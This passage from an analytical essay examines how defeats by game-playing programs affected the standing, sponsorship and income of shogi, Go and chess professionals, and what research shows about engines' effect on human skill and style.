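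After five games, each side had won one and three were drawn. Kasparov then made a serious mistake in the opening of the sixth and lost. Matsubara thinks Kasparov was probably still the stronger player and that he lost because of the pressure. If so, the match was a poor measure of strength and the kind of defeat the Japan Shogi Association feared.

FIDE was most clearly involved in early 2003, when it sanctioned Kasparov's match against Deep Junior in New York as an official world championship between human and machine. They drew 3–3. Vladimir Kramnik had drawn 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain the previous October, when he too held a title outside FIDE. He was FIDE's own champion when he played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006, but the match was still arranged privately with a promoter and a German industrial sponsor, RAG. Kramnik received $500,000 for playing and would have received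 another $500,000 for winning. He lost 4–2. Like the shogi professionals, he had a copy of the program to practise with, and its developers could make only limited changes during the match.

Chess organisers also tried letting programs enter tournaments. In 1988 Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles at a tournament in Long Beach, California, but could not collect a prize. Junior scored 4½ points out of 9 against an elite field at Dortmund in 2000. Such invitations became rare, and engines now have their own competitions and rating lists.

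There are good reasons to treat tournaments differently from matches. In a match, only the player who agreed to face the program has to play it. In a tournament, any entrant may have to play it, and one who loses to it can drop below a rival who never met it. The entrants are also competing for rating points, qualifying places and prizes, which are of no use to a program. An exhibition match avoids these problems and is easier to sell.

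### Handicaps and honorary ranks in Go

Handicap stones gave Go professionals a gentler way to test programs, because organisers could reduce the number of stones as a program improved. If a program won with four stones, the professional lost little prestige, and everyone learned roughly how large the gap in strength was.

The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo ran an annual series of this kind, the Densei-sen or "Electric Sage" tournament. In 2013 the program side received four stones and won one of the two games. The Go professional O Meien wrote that programs had improved by about one stone a year for almost a decade, but had come no closer to the top players in the past year. He could not tell whether the existing methods would ever produce an equal contest. In February 2014 the Nihon Ki-in tried a different format, matches on a small 9-by-9 board. *The Power Report (Part 4)*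 (Power, 2014) says that the Japanese program Zen lost to both of its professional opponents without winning a game, although it came within half a point in one game.

These events were limited because they measured only the programs that entered. On 23 March 2016, Zen still needed a three-stone handicap to beat Kōichi Kobayashi, a former champion, though AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 on level terms in a match that ended in Seoul eight days earlier.

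The Korea Baduk Association supported that match and gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank afterwards. Google paid for the match. Lee received $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for the game he won, while DeepMind gave the $1 million winner's prize to charities and Go organisations. The Korean association could be generous more easily than its Japanese counterpart in shogi because hardly anyone expected Lee to lose. He had predicted a 5–0 or 4–1 win. The shogi directors had watched programs improve for years and knew their players might lose.

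By May 2017, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, nobody could be so confident. The Chinese Weiqi Association still organised the event with Google and the provincial sports authorities, and afterwards gave AlphaGo a professional 9-dan rank. Ke lost 3–0 and received $300,000. The Chinese authorities stopped live coverage shortly before the first game, so the government, not the association, controlled publicity.

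Japan went furthest in treating a program as a competitor. In March 2017 the Nihon Ki-in held the World Go Championship in Osaka. The four entrants were DeepZenGo, a new version of Zen, and one champion each from Japan, China and South Korea. The specialist Go and shogi channel broadcast it live from 21 to 24 March. DeepZenGo beat Yūta Iyama of Japan but lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of South Korea. Park won the tournament.

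Two days later the Electric Sage tournament dropped its handicap for the first time. In the previous four years the programs had taken three or four stones and won half the games, according to Power (2017) in *The Power Report*. This time DeepZenGo and the Chinese program FineArt each played Ryō Ichiriki, a 7-dan, without a handicap, and both programs won.

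## Did losing to programs cost professionals their standing?

In 2005 the Japan Shogi Association's directors expected a public defeat to make professionals look weak and to lower the price of their games. By May 2017 the reigning Meijin had lost twice to Ponanza, and Go's best players had lost to AlphaGo. Since then shogi's income from sponsors appears to have held up, Go in Japan has struggled and chess has grown. The effect of the defeats is harder to judge, because much else happened at the same time.

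### The price of the Ryūō games

The best before-and-after figure is the fee that the Yomiuri newspaper pays the association for exclusive use of games from the Ryūō tournament. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment of May 2025, the newspaper paid 341.5 million yen in fiscal 2006, the year after the permission rule. For recent years, the newspaper and the association said only that the fee is more than 300 million yen. On those figures, it has fallen by 12% at most, before adjusting for inflation, and may have risen. Meanwhile, the Yomiuri's circulation dropped from about 10 million copies to under 6 million, which would have given the newspaper reason to pay less even if no professional had lost to a program.

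The winner's prize was 42 million yen in 2013 and is now 44 million. The rise in consumption tax from 5% to 10% accounts for the whole increase.

There are also more titles and more sponsors than before. The Eiō brought the number of major titles to eight, and when Dwango gave it up in 2020, the association found the confectionery company Fujiya to take over. Since 2018, the property company Hulic, the tea maker Ito En and the security firm ALSOK have added their names to older titles. The Ryūō has six co-sponsors. One of them, the financial group Nomura (2024), says it wanted to support both the players and the industry. Newspapers still organise most titles, but they now share the cost.

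Most of the players are not rich. According to the District Court's judgment, the association paid 937 million yen in game fees in fiscal 2022, an average of about 3.75 million for each professional (women's professionals included), and 296 million in prizes. Statista's *Highest earning professional Shogi players in Japan in 2023* puts the income of Sōta Fujii, the dominant player of the 2020s, at 186 million yen, equivalent to about 15% of all fees and prizes in the previous fiscal year. The previous record was Yoshiharu Habu's 166 million in 1995, so the top income in shogi grew by only 12% in 28 years.

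Individual professionals did not lose their colleagues' respect by losing to a program. Amahiko Satō retained the Meijin title within weeks of his second defeat by Ponanza. Ichiyo Shimizu, who lost to Akara in 2010, was the association's president by March 2026.

### Fujii's timing

The outlook seemed much worse in early 2017. Noboru Kosaku, a shogi player and researcher, told Quartz of "a real fear" that AI could threaten professionals' status in Japan. The same article described a new comic in which computers begin to destroy professional shogi in 2030 and human players lose their following. But the Miura affair had just shaken the association, and press coverage that winter mixed the worry that professionals were weaker than programs with the worry that they might be using programs to cheat.

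Fujii turned professional in October 2016, aged 14. Satō lost his first game to Ponanza on 1 April 2017 and his second on 20 May. Aichi Prefecture's official profile of Fujii records that he reached 11 straight wins on 4 April, the longest run by any player from his debut. By 26 June he had won 29 in a row, a record for any professional. The public therefore saw the final human defeat and the arrival of the most popular player in decades within the same three months. Fujii won his first title in July 2020, during the pandemic, when many people were at home with time to watch a two-day game. Anyone who simply compares the years before 2013 with those after 2017 would wrongly credit the computers with the effects of Fujii's popularity and the pandemic.

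Viewing figures give some idea of how much audience interest depends on the human story. The Yomiuri streams the second afternoon of each game in the Ryūō title match for free. The per-game figures below are calculated from totals given by the Tokyo High Court (2026).

| Title match | Games | Views | Views per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1.32 million | 220,000 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1.43 million | 356,000 |
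| 2024 | 6 | 1.01 million | 168,000 |

Fujii won all three matches. During the 2023 match he became the first player to hold all eight titles at once, and by the 2024 match he had lost one. Programs were far stronger than people throughout, so their strength can hardly explain why the audience rose by more than half and then fell by more than half. Three matches are a small sample, though, and competing streams took some of the views.

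The number of people who play is a different measure, and the figures for shogi and Go can be checked against each other. The changes below come from government surveys that the Nihon Ki-in's reform committee cites. The surveys include online play.

| Period | Shogi players | Go players |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2011 | −11.0% | −25.3% |
| 2011 to 2016 | −7.5% | −8.3% |
| 2016 to 2021 | −7.2% | −25.3% |

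Shogi lost players fastest before any program had beaten an active regular professional, and more slowly afterwards. Go lost players at the same rate between 2006 and 2011 as in the five years after AlphaGo. The last survey also took place during the pandemic, which kept many older players away from their clubs.

The Japan Productivity Center's *「レジャー白書2026」（速報版）詳細資料* (2026) found that 4.2% of people aged 15 to 79 played shogi at least once in 2025 and 1.0% played Go. The survey had 3,279 respondents, so the Go figure represents about 33 people and has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. Go players spent 16,400 yen a year on their game, while shogi players spent 6,700. Of all respondents, 2.6% said they would like to play Go, so the Nihon Ki-in may have more of a recruitment problem than an image problem.

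### Watching with an engine's verdict

Engines have also helped professionals find an audience. In *対局というコミュニケーション*, a conversation published in the business federation Keidanren's magazine, Habu and Fujii (2022) discussed the winning percentages that broadcasts now show. Fujii said that spectators once had no indication of who was ahead, which made shogi hard to follow, and that they could now enjoy it rather like a sport. Habu added that a player at 90% can drop to 5% or even zero by choosing the second-best move. In the same issue, the association put its online and media audience in the millions.

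The display shows every viewer, all day, that a machine evaluates the position better than the Meijin does, yet people still watch. The directors did not foresee this in 2005.

In March 2026, the Go and shogi channel's programme council discussed showing engine evaluations on screen. The broadcaster reported that the growing number of *miru-shō*, fans who watch shogi, want to see evaluations and suggested moves, while older fans say they do not need them. One council member objected to treating the engine as an all-powerful god, saying that people are moved by seeing humans compete with their own abilities, and proposed a way to switch the evaluations off. The broadcaster said it had not decided how much to show.

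Some people have made small businesses out of engine evaluations. Hijikata and Kurokawa (2025), in *棋譜事件控訴審判決*, describe a streamer who earned money from "evaluation-value broadcasts", in which he followed a channel's live coverage, copied each move onto his own board and chatted with his viewers. In January 2025 the Osaka High Court held that this real-time copying was unlawful, reversing a lower court that had treated the moves as facts anyone could use.

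### What the Yomiuri pays for

The Tokyo High Court dealt with a harder case on 12 March 2026. A YouTuber had replayed the moves of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 Ryūō title matches in 179 videos on the days of the games. He used his own board, gave his own commentary and, by his account, showed an engine's evaluations. The organisers' rules barred anyone from reproducing a whole game on the day. For the first 60 days, a licensee could normally use only 30 moves and three diagrams.

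The High Court ordered the YouTuber to pay the Yomiuri 3.25 million yen. It accepted that copyright does not protect the record of a game, but found that the record still has the character of intellectual property and deserves some protection. It held that he had gone beyond fair competition by copying whole games on the same day, in competition with the organisers who had paid for them. The District Court had awarded 8.4 million yen for the first two matches alone because it based damages on the number of videos. The High Court used the number of moves instead and arrived at 150,000 to 250,000 yen a game.

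The District Court reasoned that many shogi fans are satisfied once they know the moves, whereas baseball fans need to see the play and find the score a poor substitute. It also reasoned that the moves are worth most on the day they are played. The High Court adopted most of the District Court's reasoning. Nobody would pay 300 million yen for a game that a free engine played against itself, even though it can be stronger than any Ryūō match. The moves the newspaper sells are valuable as news, before the result is known, of what two particular people decided with a title at stake.

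The High Court also doubted that the Yomiuri could recover its costs from co-sponsors, streaming rights and advertising. The newspaper had spent more than 108 million yen promoting the first two matches, on top of the contract fee. The judges inferred that it also wanted less tangible benefits, such as public recognition. Those benefits depend on professionals' prestige, and the Yomiuri was still paying for them years after the Meijin lost to a program.

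The judgment needs some caution as evidence about audiences, because the Yomiuri and the association had an interest in arguing that fans care mainly about the moves. After the Osaka ruling, the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo (2025) recalled saying that the parties needed to prove how much the moves contribute to people's decision to watch. He later read the Tokyo file and, in his commentary on the 2026 judgment, reports that a statement by the former association president Yasumitsu Satō was important evidence and that the YouTuber produced nothing to overturn it. Matsuo narrowly supports the outcome. Other copyright specialists accept a ban on live copying but think this ruling went too far. Saito and Makiuchi (2026), in *Free Use or Free Riding?*, describe the limits on using game records as controversial worldwide.

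The court awarded the shogi association nothing. The association said it had expected its paid app to gain about 3,000 members a year around its centenary in 2024, but membership had fallen, which it blamed on unlicensed streamers. The court was not persuaded, because people could already follow the Ryūō games live and free from official sources. The association does have reason to worry, since tournament contracts provide about half of its income. Its complaint in court was that streamers were showing its games for free, with engine evaluations as an added attraction. Nobody in the case argued that professionals' games had lost value because programs play better.

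### Go since AlphaGo

The Nihon Ki-in is in financial difficulty. Its reform committee warns that if deficits continue, net assets will eventually fall below 500 million yen, leaving the association short of safe working capital. Most of the causes the committee gives are long-standing. Between fiscal 1985 and 2023, the number of professionals the association pays, including retired ones, rose from 308 to 426. Tournament revenue has not fallen much, but tournaments have become less profitable. The committee also notes that the association directs most of its marketing at people who are already good at Go.

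Fairbairn's *Japanese pro earnings 2024* lists the winnings of Japan's leading Go players. Ryō Ichiriki came first with 121.8 million yen, in a year when he won the Ing Cup, an international event with a first prize of $400,000. Yūta Iyama came second with 57.4 million, and the seventh-placed player made just 13.4 million. In March 2025 the Nihon Ki-in stopped updating a news site because too few people subscribed. This suggests that Go is short of followers, but losing to programs may not be the reason, since shogi's champions also lost to programs and shogi has not had the same trouble.

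Prize money for leading Go players did not collapse in South Korea or China after professionals lost to programs. In South Korea, Shin Jin-seo won about 1.48 billion won in prizes in 2023, a national record, although the 1.41 billion Lee Sedol won in 2014 was worth somewhat more after inflation. China launched an international tournament, the Lanke Cup, in 2023, with a first prize of 1.8 million yuan.

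Lee is the best-known professional to have quit because of programs. When he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had other reasons to leave. He had been in dispute with the Korean professionals' organisation since 2016, partly over its deductions from prize money, and younger players had overtaken him.

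Lee's explanation should still be taken seriously, but it concerns his motivation, not the public's opinion of him. A month later a Korean technology company staged a televised farewell match between Lee and its program HanDol. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap and lost the other two. A sponsor was still willing to pay to see him play, even against a program that could beat him. Yonenaga seems never to have raised the possibility that a champion might lose the motivation to play.

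### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has had the longest time to show the effects of losing to programs. Its world championship prize fund fell from $3 million in 1990, when Kasparov played Karpov, to $2.5 million in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju played Ding Liren, which is well under half as much after inflation. But Kasparov's break with FIDE had split the title well before Deep Blue beat him, and rival champions make it harder to attract sponsors. The principal sponsor in 2024 was Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer.

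Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, although many are inactive. Online chess took off in 2020 with the pandemic, the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* and the popularity of players who stream their games. In 2025 the Esports World Cup in Riyadh included chess, with $1.5 million in prizes. This growth came more than twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, so the defeat did not prevent it and probably did little to cause it.

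Chess organisers managed this without the kind of exclusivity the Yomiuri has. In November 2016 a federal judge in New York refused to stop other websites from relaying the moves of that year's world championship match. Much of the money has instead gone to platforms and personalities, so FIDE has less control over it than the shogi association has over its titles.

### Was the fear mistaken?

One view is that the directors were wrong. In an essay published by Keio University, a shogi professional asks whether shogi declined after AI overtook the players and answers "Not at all", because AI has become a partner instead of an enemy. The Ryūō fee, the new sponsors and the popularity of broadcasts that show an engine's evaluation all fit this view. Chess provides the best support for it, since no chess association controlled when champions played computers.

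The other view is that the permission rule worked, because it helped delay the first loss by an active professional to a program until 2013. By then Dwango was streaming shogi to a young audience, and sponsors had had years to get used to the idea that professionals could lose to programs. In 2005, the public would have learned of a loss only from newspapers.

The evidence favours the first view for the defeats that actually happened. The two views differ mainly about how a defeat in 2005 would have affected professionals' standing, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Kasparov's loss is the nearest comparison, but chess professionals did not depend on annual newspaper contracts, so they had less to lose from bad publicity.

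Contract fees could settle part of the question. The Yomiuri sponsors both the Ryūō and the Kisei, one of the major Go titles. Between March 2013 and early 2016 programs had beaten active shogi professionals on level terms, but no Go professional was publicly known to have lost such a game. Fujii had not yet appeared either. For contracts renewed in that period, the effect of defeat would be roughly

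(percentage change in the Ryūō fee) − (percentage change in the Kisei fee).

If, for example, the Yomiuri's fee for the Ryūō fell by 10% and its fee for the Kisei by 8%, falling circulation would explain most of the Ryūō's drop, and defeat by programs would explain at most two percentage points. The same comparison for the Asahi and the Mainichi, which also sponsor titles in both games, would show whether the Yomiuri was unusual. The newspapers keep these figures confidential, and the terms of the recent Ryūō contracts are blacked out in the published judgments.

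The most useful evidence for the years of the permission rule would be the sponsors' records from before 2013, especially any surveys asking readers whether a professional's defeat would make them lose interest. The association's accounts for 2005 to 2012 would also help if they separate renewals from new contracts. Broadcasters could study the present more easily. If the Go and shogi channel adopted its council member's suggestion and let viewers turn off the engine's evaluation, it would learn how many did so and whether they watched for longer.

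## The case for allowing engines, and what they did to human skill

Professionals in shogi, chess and Go may not consult engines during ordinary games, but they may study with them freely between games. In correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other moves over months, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines during games. The main worry about both policies is that people who can always consult a stronger engine will stop learning to judge positions for themselves.

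### Private study

A ban on studying with engines would be almost impossible to enforce. Professionals prepare at home, often with free programs, and bring only what they remember to the venue. A referee cannot tell whether a new opening move came from an engine, a training partner or the player's own analysis, so a ban would mainly penalise the players who obeyed it.

Engines also help players who lack strong opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, tested this with early chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained almost unobtainable in the Soviet Union until about 1989. They used the records of about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. For the years when only Western players could buy the machines, their comparison amounts to

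effect = (change in Western players' ratings) − (change in Soviet players' ratings).

The subtraction removes anything that helped both groups equally, such as better opening books. Access to a chess computer raised a player's rating by about 11 points, which lifts the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516. This is an average over everyone who could have bought a machine. If only a quarter of them trained with one and the others gained nothing, the users improved by about 44 points.

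Other details fit this explanation. The two groups followed similar trends before 1977, and Soviet players caught up after 1989. Only players weaker than the machines of the day improved. Early computers always opened with the same move when they had White, so their owners usually played White against them, and the owners' results improved more with White than with Black. The Soviet catch-up is weaker evidence than the rest, because the collapse of the Soviet Union changed much else in its players' lives.

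Players with few tournaments nearby gained the most from engines, which is a fairness argument for allowing engine study. Without engines, players from big cities and strong chess countries would regain their advantage. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) makes a similar point about Magnus Carlsen, who reached the top of the world rankings from Norway, a country with little chess history.

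But once an association allows engine study, even professionals who dislike working with engines have little choice but to do so, because ratings and titles are relative. If two rivals each spend a thousand hours a year with an engine and improve equally, neither gains on the other, but if one of them stopped, that player would fall behind.

### Engines during correspondence games

The rules that ICCF (2026) brought into force in January require every event it rates to follow ICCF playing rules, "including allowing the use of computers". ICCF added those words after its 2025 congress. National federations can no longer get an ICCF rating for engine-free tournaments.

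The first argument for allowing engines in correspondence play is again that a ban would be hard to enforce. Correspondence players have no arbiter in the room, and their games can last nearly two years. The clock for the Pan American team championship, for example, runs for 650 days. A ban would depend on trust, and an honest player who lost could never be sure whether the opponent had used an engine.

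The second argument is that directing an engine is a skill. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) gives examples from his own games. In one, he reached a position from a 2014 opening book, which recommended castling. Engines of the time also favored castling because it kept White a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the dark squares and White could make no progress. Edwards had worked out that a rook move led to a different endgame, which he could win. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate, and he reached it by move 77.

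Edwards won the 32nd world championship, but he doubts that such wins will remain possible. He finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards himself had finished nine ahead in a North American event as late as 1996. He recently checked his old games with modern engines and found serious mistakes in almost all of them. Engines have removed most of the mistakes that made those games winnable, and strong events now regularly end without a win.

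A simple calculation shows how quickly the competition disappears. In a section of 13 players who all play each other once, there are 78 games. If each game independently has a probability q of producing a winner, the chance that all 78 end in draws is

(1 − q)⁷⁸.

At q = 10% this probability is less than one in 3,000. At q = 2% it is about 21%, and even when somebody wins, one or two games decide the event. Most players finish level, and the ICCF normally separates them by a tie-break unless the organisers have announced in advance that ties will stand.

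The rules now encourage players to take risks in multi-stage events, including the world championship cycle. A player generally needs more wins than losses to finish first or move up a level, so nobody advances if every game is a draw. The 2025 congress also created a full championship cycle for Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. This makes stored opening analysis much less useful, but engines still play the rest of the game as well as ever, and neither change reduces the accuracy that causes the draws.

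In one of his games from the final, Edwards's judgement added something to the engine's analysis. He found a plan that engines had missed, which was to lure one of Black's pawns forward and then attack on the other side. The plan needed dozens of quiet moves, and he calculated that it would take too long under the rule that a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

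The American league CCLA has kept both forms of the game. Players may consult engines in its "Advanced" games, but only books and databases of past games in its "Traditional" ones. They may not ask another person for help in either form. The league has to rely heavily on players' honesty, and even Traditional players use engine analysis indirectly, because the databases contain games by people who prepared with engines. Still, it offers a choice that the ICCF's rated events do not. By allowing engines, the ICCF has avoided the problem of engine cheating altogether, but as a result its best players can hardly win a game.

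### Better moves in Go

Go provides the clearest evidence that professionals improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they had KataGo, an engine far stronger than any person, choose a move of its own. They then measured the quality of the professional's move as

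100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the professional's move),

with both chances in percentage points. A professional whose move leaves a 47% chance when KataGo's would have left 50% scores 97.

The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong engines became available the following year. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. If all 30 moves that each player makes in this part of the game improved by that much, the gain would total about 18 points, which is large for players who were already the best in the world.

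Shin and colleagues also studied novelty by identifying the first move in each game that made the whole sequence different from every earlier game in the database. After AlphaGo, this move came sooner. Such moves also improved by about 1.1 points, more than other moves did. They had been 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016, but were only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

South Korea provides better evidence than the timing alone that engines caused the improvement, because some players there had no access to the new engines during military service. In a review of the Go research, Bilalić and colleagues report that these players did not improve significantly, while others did. Soldiers presumably also had less time to practise in other ways, which may explain part of the difference. The review also found that younger professionals gained considerably more than older ones.

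Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the engine's moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's recommendations had improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played before, yet the improvement extended to about move 50.

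These tests rule out the possibility that players were simply repeating whole games memorised at home. But much of Go opening knowledge concerns one corner at a time, so a player can face a new whole-board position and still recognise a corner that an engine has analysed. The player may also have memorised the second-best move in that corner, which would count as a disagreement with KataGo. The results therefore make it likely that professionals learned principles they could apply in new positions, but they do not show how much of the gain came from principles and how much from knowing more patterns.

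Some players thought they had more to learn than patterns. Shin and colleagues quote Lee, who said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he "must study Go more".

### A slower change in chess

Chess professionals improved too, but more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared over 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. About half the moves were by the top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, and the rest were by their opponents. Accuracy rose fairly steadily among the top players. Only the juniors improved suddenly, in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002.

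Engines that learned by playing against themselves, which began reaching chess players in 2018, had no comparable effect. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but the measured accuracy of the best players as a group did not jump to match. Both can be true, because a player can aim for different positions without choosing more accurate moves in them.

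The difference from Go probably comes from when players first had engines stronger than themselves to train with. Chess professionals had them from the early 2000s, while Go professionals had none until 2017. Go players therefore made in about eighteen months the progress that had taken chess players twenty years.

Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game because professionals at this level know them by heart. Chess preparation often runs much deeper, so some memorised play remains in the data. A player who follows home analysis to move 20 still gets credit for ten accurate moves. Part of the steady rise in chess accuracy may therefore come from deeper preparation, which the study cannot separate from better decisions at the board.

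### Practice that teaches less than it seems to

The benefits look less certain among ordinary players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a free online chess platform, through 403,000 games against programs. After each game, players could ask an engine to mark every move and show a better one. The study checked whether people who had asked for more analysis later played more accurately.

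Riedl and Bogert found that analysing games had no effect on average. Players who had analysed their defeats did better afterwards, while those who had analysed their wins did slightly worse. But players analysed only 11% of their defeats and 21% of their wins, and those who analysed their defeats tended to be stronger and more motivated. The benefit of analysing defeats disappeared once Riedl and Bogert allowed for motivation, which suggests that keen players would have improved by some other method.

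That conclusion depends on a difficult correction for motivation. The researchers couldn't observe motivation directly, so they relied partly on whether a player had yet discovered the analysis feature. Keen players presumably discover it sooner, in which case the correction may remove some real learning along with the effect of motivation. The study also concerns people reviewing casual games, which is very different from a professional spending a day on one position.

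Riedl and Bogert found that each analysis was associated with a larger improvement among stronger players than among weaker ones, so the gap tended to widen. They did not adjust this particular result for motivation. Gaessler and Piezunka had found the opposite for the 1980s, when chess computers helped weaker players catch up. A plausible reason is that practice partners were scarce then, and a computer gave one to players who had none. On Lichess everyone has the same engine, and players differ mainly in how they use it.

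People may use engines badly even when they know better. In an experiment with members of a chess club, Poulidis and colleagues (2025) found that help on demand hindered their learning. Glessmer (2026), who teaches university teachers, stresses that the participants wanted to improve and knew that pressing the help button would harm their progress, but pressed it anyway. About 40% would have chosen future training without the button. Professionals may have more self-control than these learners, but apprentices in shogi and Go now grow up with the same temptation.

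Some coaches respond by having players train without computers. Fraser's *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book* describes the methods of Roman Vidonyak, who trains the Uzbek grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov. They work on 17 skills at a board, without any device, for eight hours a day and 10 to 14 days at a time. This suggests that at least one leading coach thinks engine study leaves gaps in players' skills. Fraser also quotes an article arguing that long-term strategy has become secondary for young grandmasters because computers taught them to play differently.

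Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who had access to chess computers became worse at punishing an opponent's blunder. A human practice partner gets tired and makes occasional gross mistakes, whereas a machine plays at a consistent level, so people who practised against machines had less experience of exploiting blunders. These players gained other skills and still won more often overall, so a measure of average strength would not have shown the loss.

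### Variety of style

Average quality can rise while games become more alike. Suppose that players use ten openings equally often. The chance that two randomly chosen games share an opening is 10%. Then engines recommend an eleventh, which soon appears in 55% of games, while one of the old openings disappears and the other nine keep 5% each. The chance of a shared opening is now

0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325,

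or 32.5%. Compared with the past, most games contain something new, but compared with each other they have become much more uniform. The early novel moves that Shin and colleagues found in Go therefore don't prove that styles became more varied.

Riedl and Bogert measured the variety of openings played on Lichess each day. They compared the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the platform, 24 of which concerned engine analysis. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after those 24 updates and rose after the others. The fall was nearly twice as large over 30 days. They identified the relevant updates by searching the release notes for the word "analysis", a rough method, and the 15-day result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But individual players who had used more analysis were also more likely to repeat a recent opening, as one would expect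 if engine feedback narrows people's choices. A narrower repertoire can still help players by letting them get to know a few openings well.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews evidence from four centuries of recorded Go games and describes the effect of engines on professional openings as modest and short-lived. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and then declined, long before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. People who study the same games and read the same analysis tend to copy each other, whether the analysis comes from a champion or a program.

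Games with uniform openings can still be complex. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how far the fights in different parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at a random place, and assigned strong links between the groups of stones and disputed areas that changed together. Their measure, tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three groups all linked to each other at that strength have a tension of 2w. Tension therefore rises when more fights become entangled and a player can't settle one without affecting the rest.

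Cerioli and colleagues applied this to about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980. Tension was roughly level until 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and settled at a higher level than before the rise. Among amateurs, stronger players have lower tension because they avoid the messy local fights of beginners, so the increase among professionals is unlikely to be simply a by-product of greater skill. Professionals seem to have become more willing to leave several problems unresolved at once, as engines do. Unlike engines, they still make more errors as these problems accumulate.

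This is evidence against the fear that professionals would retreat into safe, memorised play. It is weaker evidence that engines caused the trend, because Go programs in 2008 were far too weak to teach professionals much about strategy. Something else must have started it, though AlphaGo may have strengthened it.

In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), chess experts also worried about a growing sameness they perceived in how people play, but all agreed that surprise and variety remain crucial in games between people. A slightly inferior move can be the best practical choice if the opponent has not prepared for it, so professionals have a reason to keep playing some moves that an engine would not recommend. Shogi players attached to a particular style have less reason for comfort. Engines rate Wataru Kamimura's favourite opening poorly, for example.

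### What players can do without the engine

Shogi professionals disagree more about what they get from engines than about whether to use them. In their 2022 conversation, Habu and Fujii both treated engine study as normal. Habu said most people use AI to make life easier, whereas shogi players use it to improve their abilities. But he did not find the engines' play beautiful. An engine picks the highest-rated move each turn, so a run of ten or twenty moves may have no consistent plan that a person can follow. Fujii thought contact with engines might change human taste.

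Habu's remark explains why a better move is not always a sign of better understanding. Professionals who understand a plan know what to do when the opponent changes course, but someone who remembers only that the engine rated a move highly may not. Habu also said that players feel fear when pieces close in on their king, so a game that an engine rates at 80% can feel much closer to the player.

A player's match rate is the share of their moves that are the same as an engine's first choice. Masashi Saito and Takeshi Itō (2021), in *A Research on the Influence of Shogi Programs Stronger than Humans on Professional Players*, used match rates and the way evaluations change during a game to look for the influence of engines on shogi professionals. This is a reasonable way to detect influence, but it cannot show whether players have become better at thinking for themselves.

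Suppose that a player makes N moves in a game, remembers m of them from engine study and has a probability p of finding the engine's choice on each of the others. The expected match rate is

[m + p(N − m)] / N.

A player who makes 40 moves, remembers none of them from study and finds the engine's choice half the time has a match rate of 50%. If the same player later remembers the engine's choice for 12 moves but finds it unaided for only 40% of the rest, the match rate rises to 58%. The player agrees with the engine more often but has become worse at finding moves unaided.

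Other features of the games distort the match rate. Some moves are so obvious that any professional would play them, and a player who steers towards positions with obvious moves will match the engine more often. In other positions several moves are equally good, and playing the engine's second choice lowers the match rate without reducing the player's chance of winning. Measures of lost winning chances, like the one Shin and colleagues used, avoid this second problem, but they cannot distinguish a remembered move from one that the player worked out.

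No one has measured the most worrying kind of skill loss among professionals. None of these studies tests whether players keep what they learned after a year without an engine, or whether they can explain their choices in unfamiliar positions. There is also no good comparison group, because hardly any leading professional now avoids engines. Researchers have found narrower losses: fewer punished blunders, less variety in amateur openings and slower learning when help is always available.

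Shogi already has one contest that tests calculation without help. Fujii won the annual championship for solving *tsume-shogi*, problems in which the solver must force checkmate, five times in a row up to 2019. He once left the 90-minute first round after about 20 minutes. He says the solutions seldom appear directly in his games, but that spending up to several hours on one problem has taught him to think at length about difficult positions. Organisers could give old problem sets to new apprentices who have not seen them and compare the scores, though this would test only the endgame.

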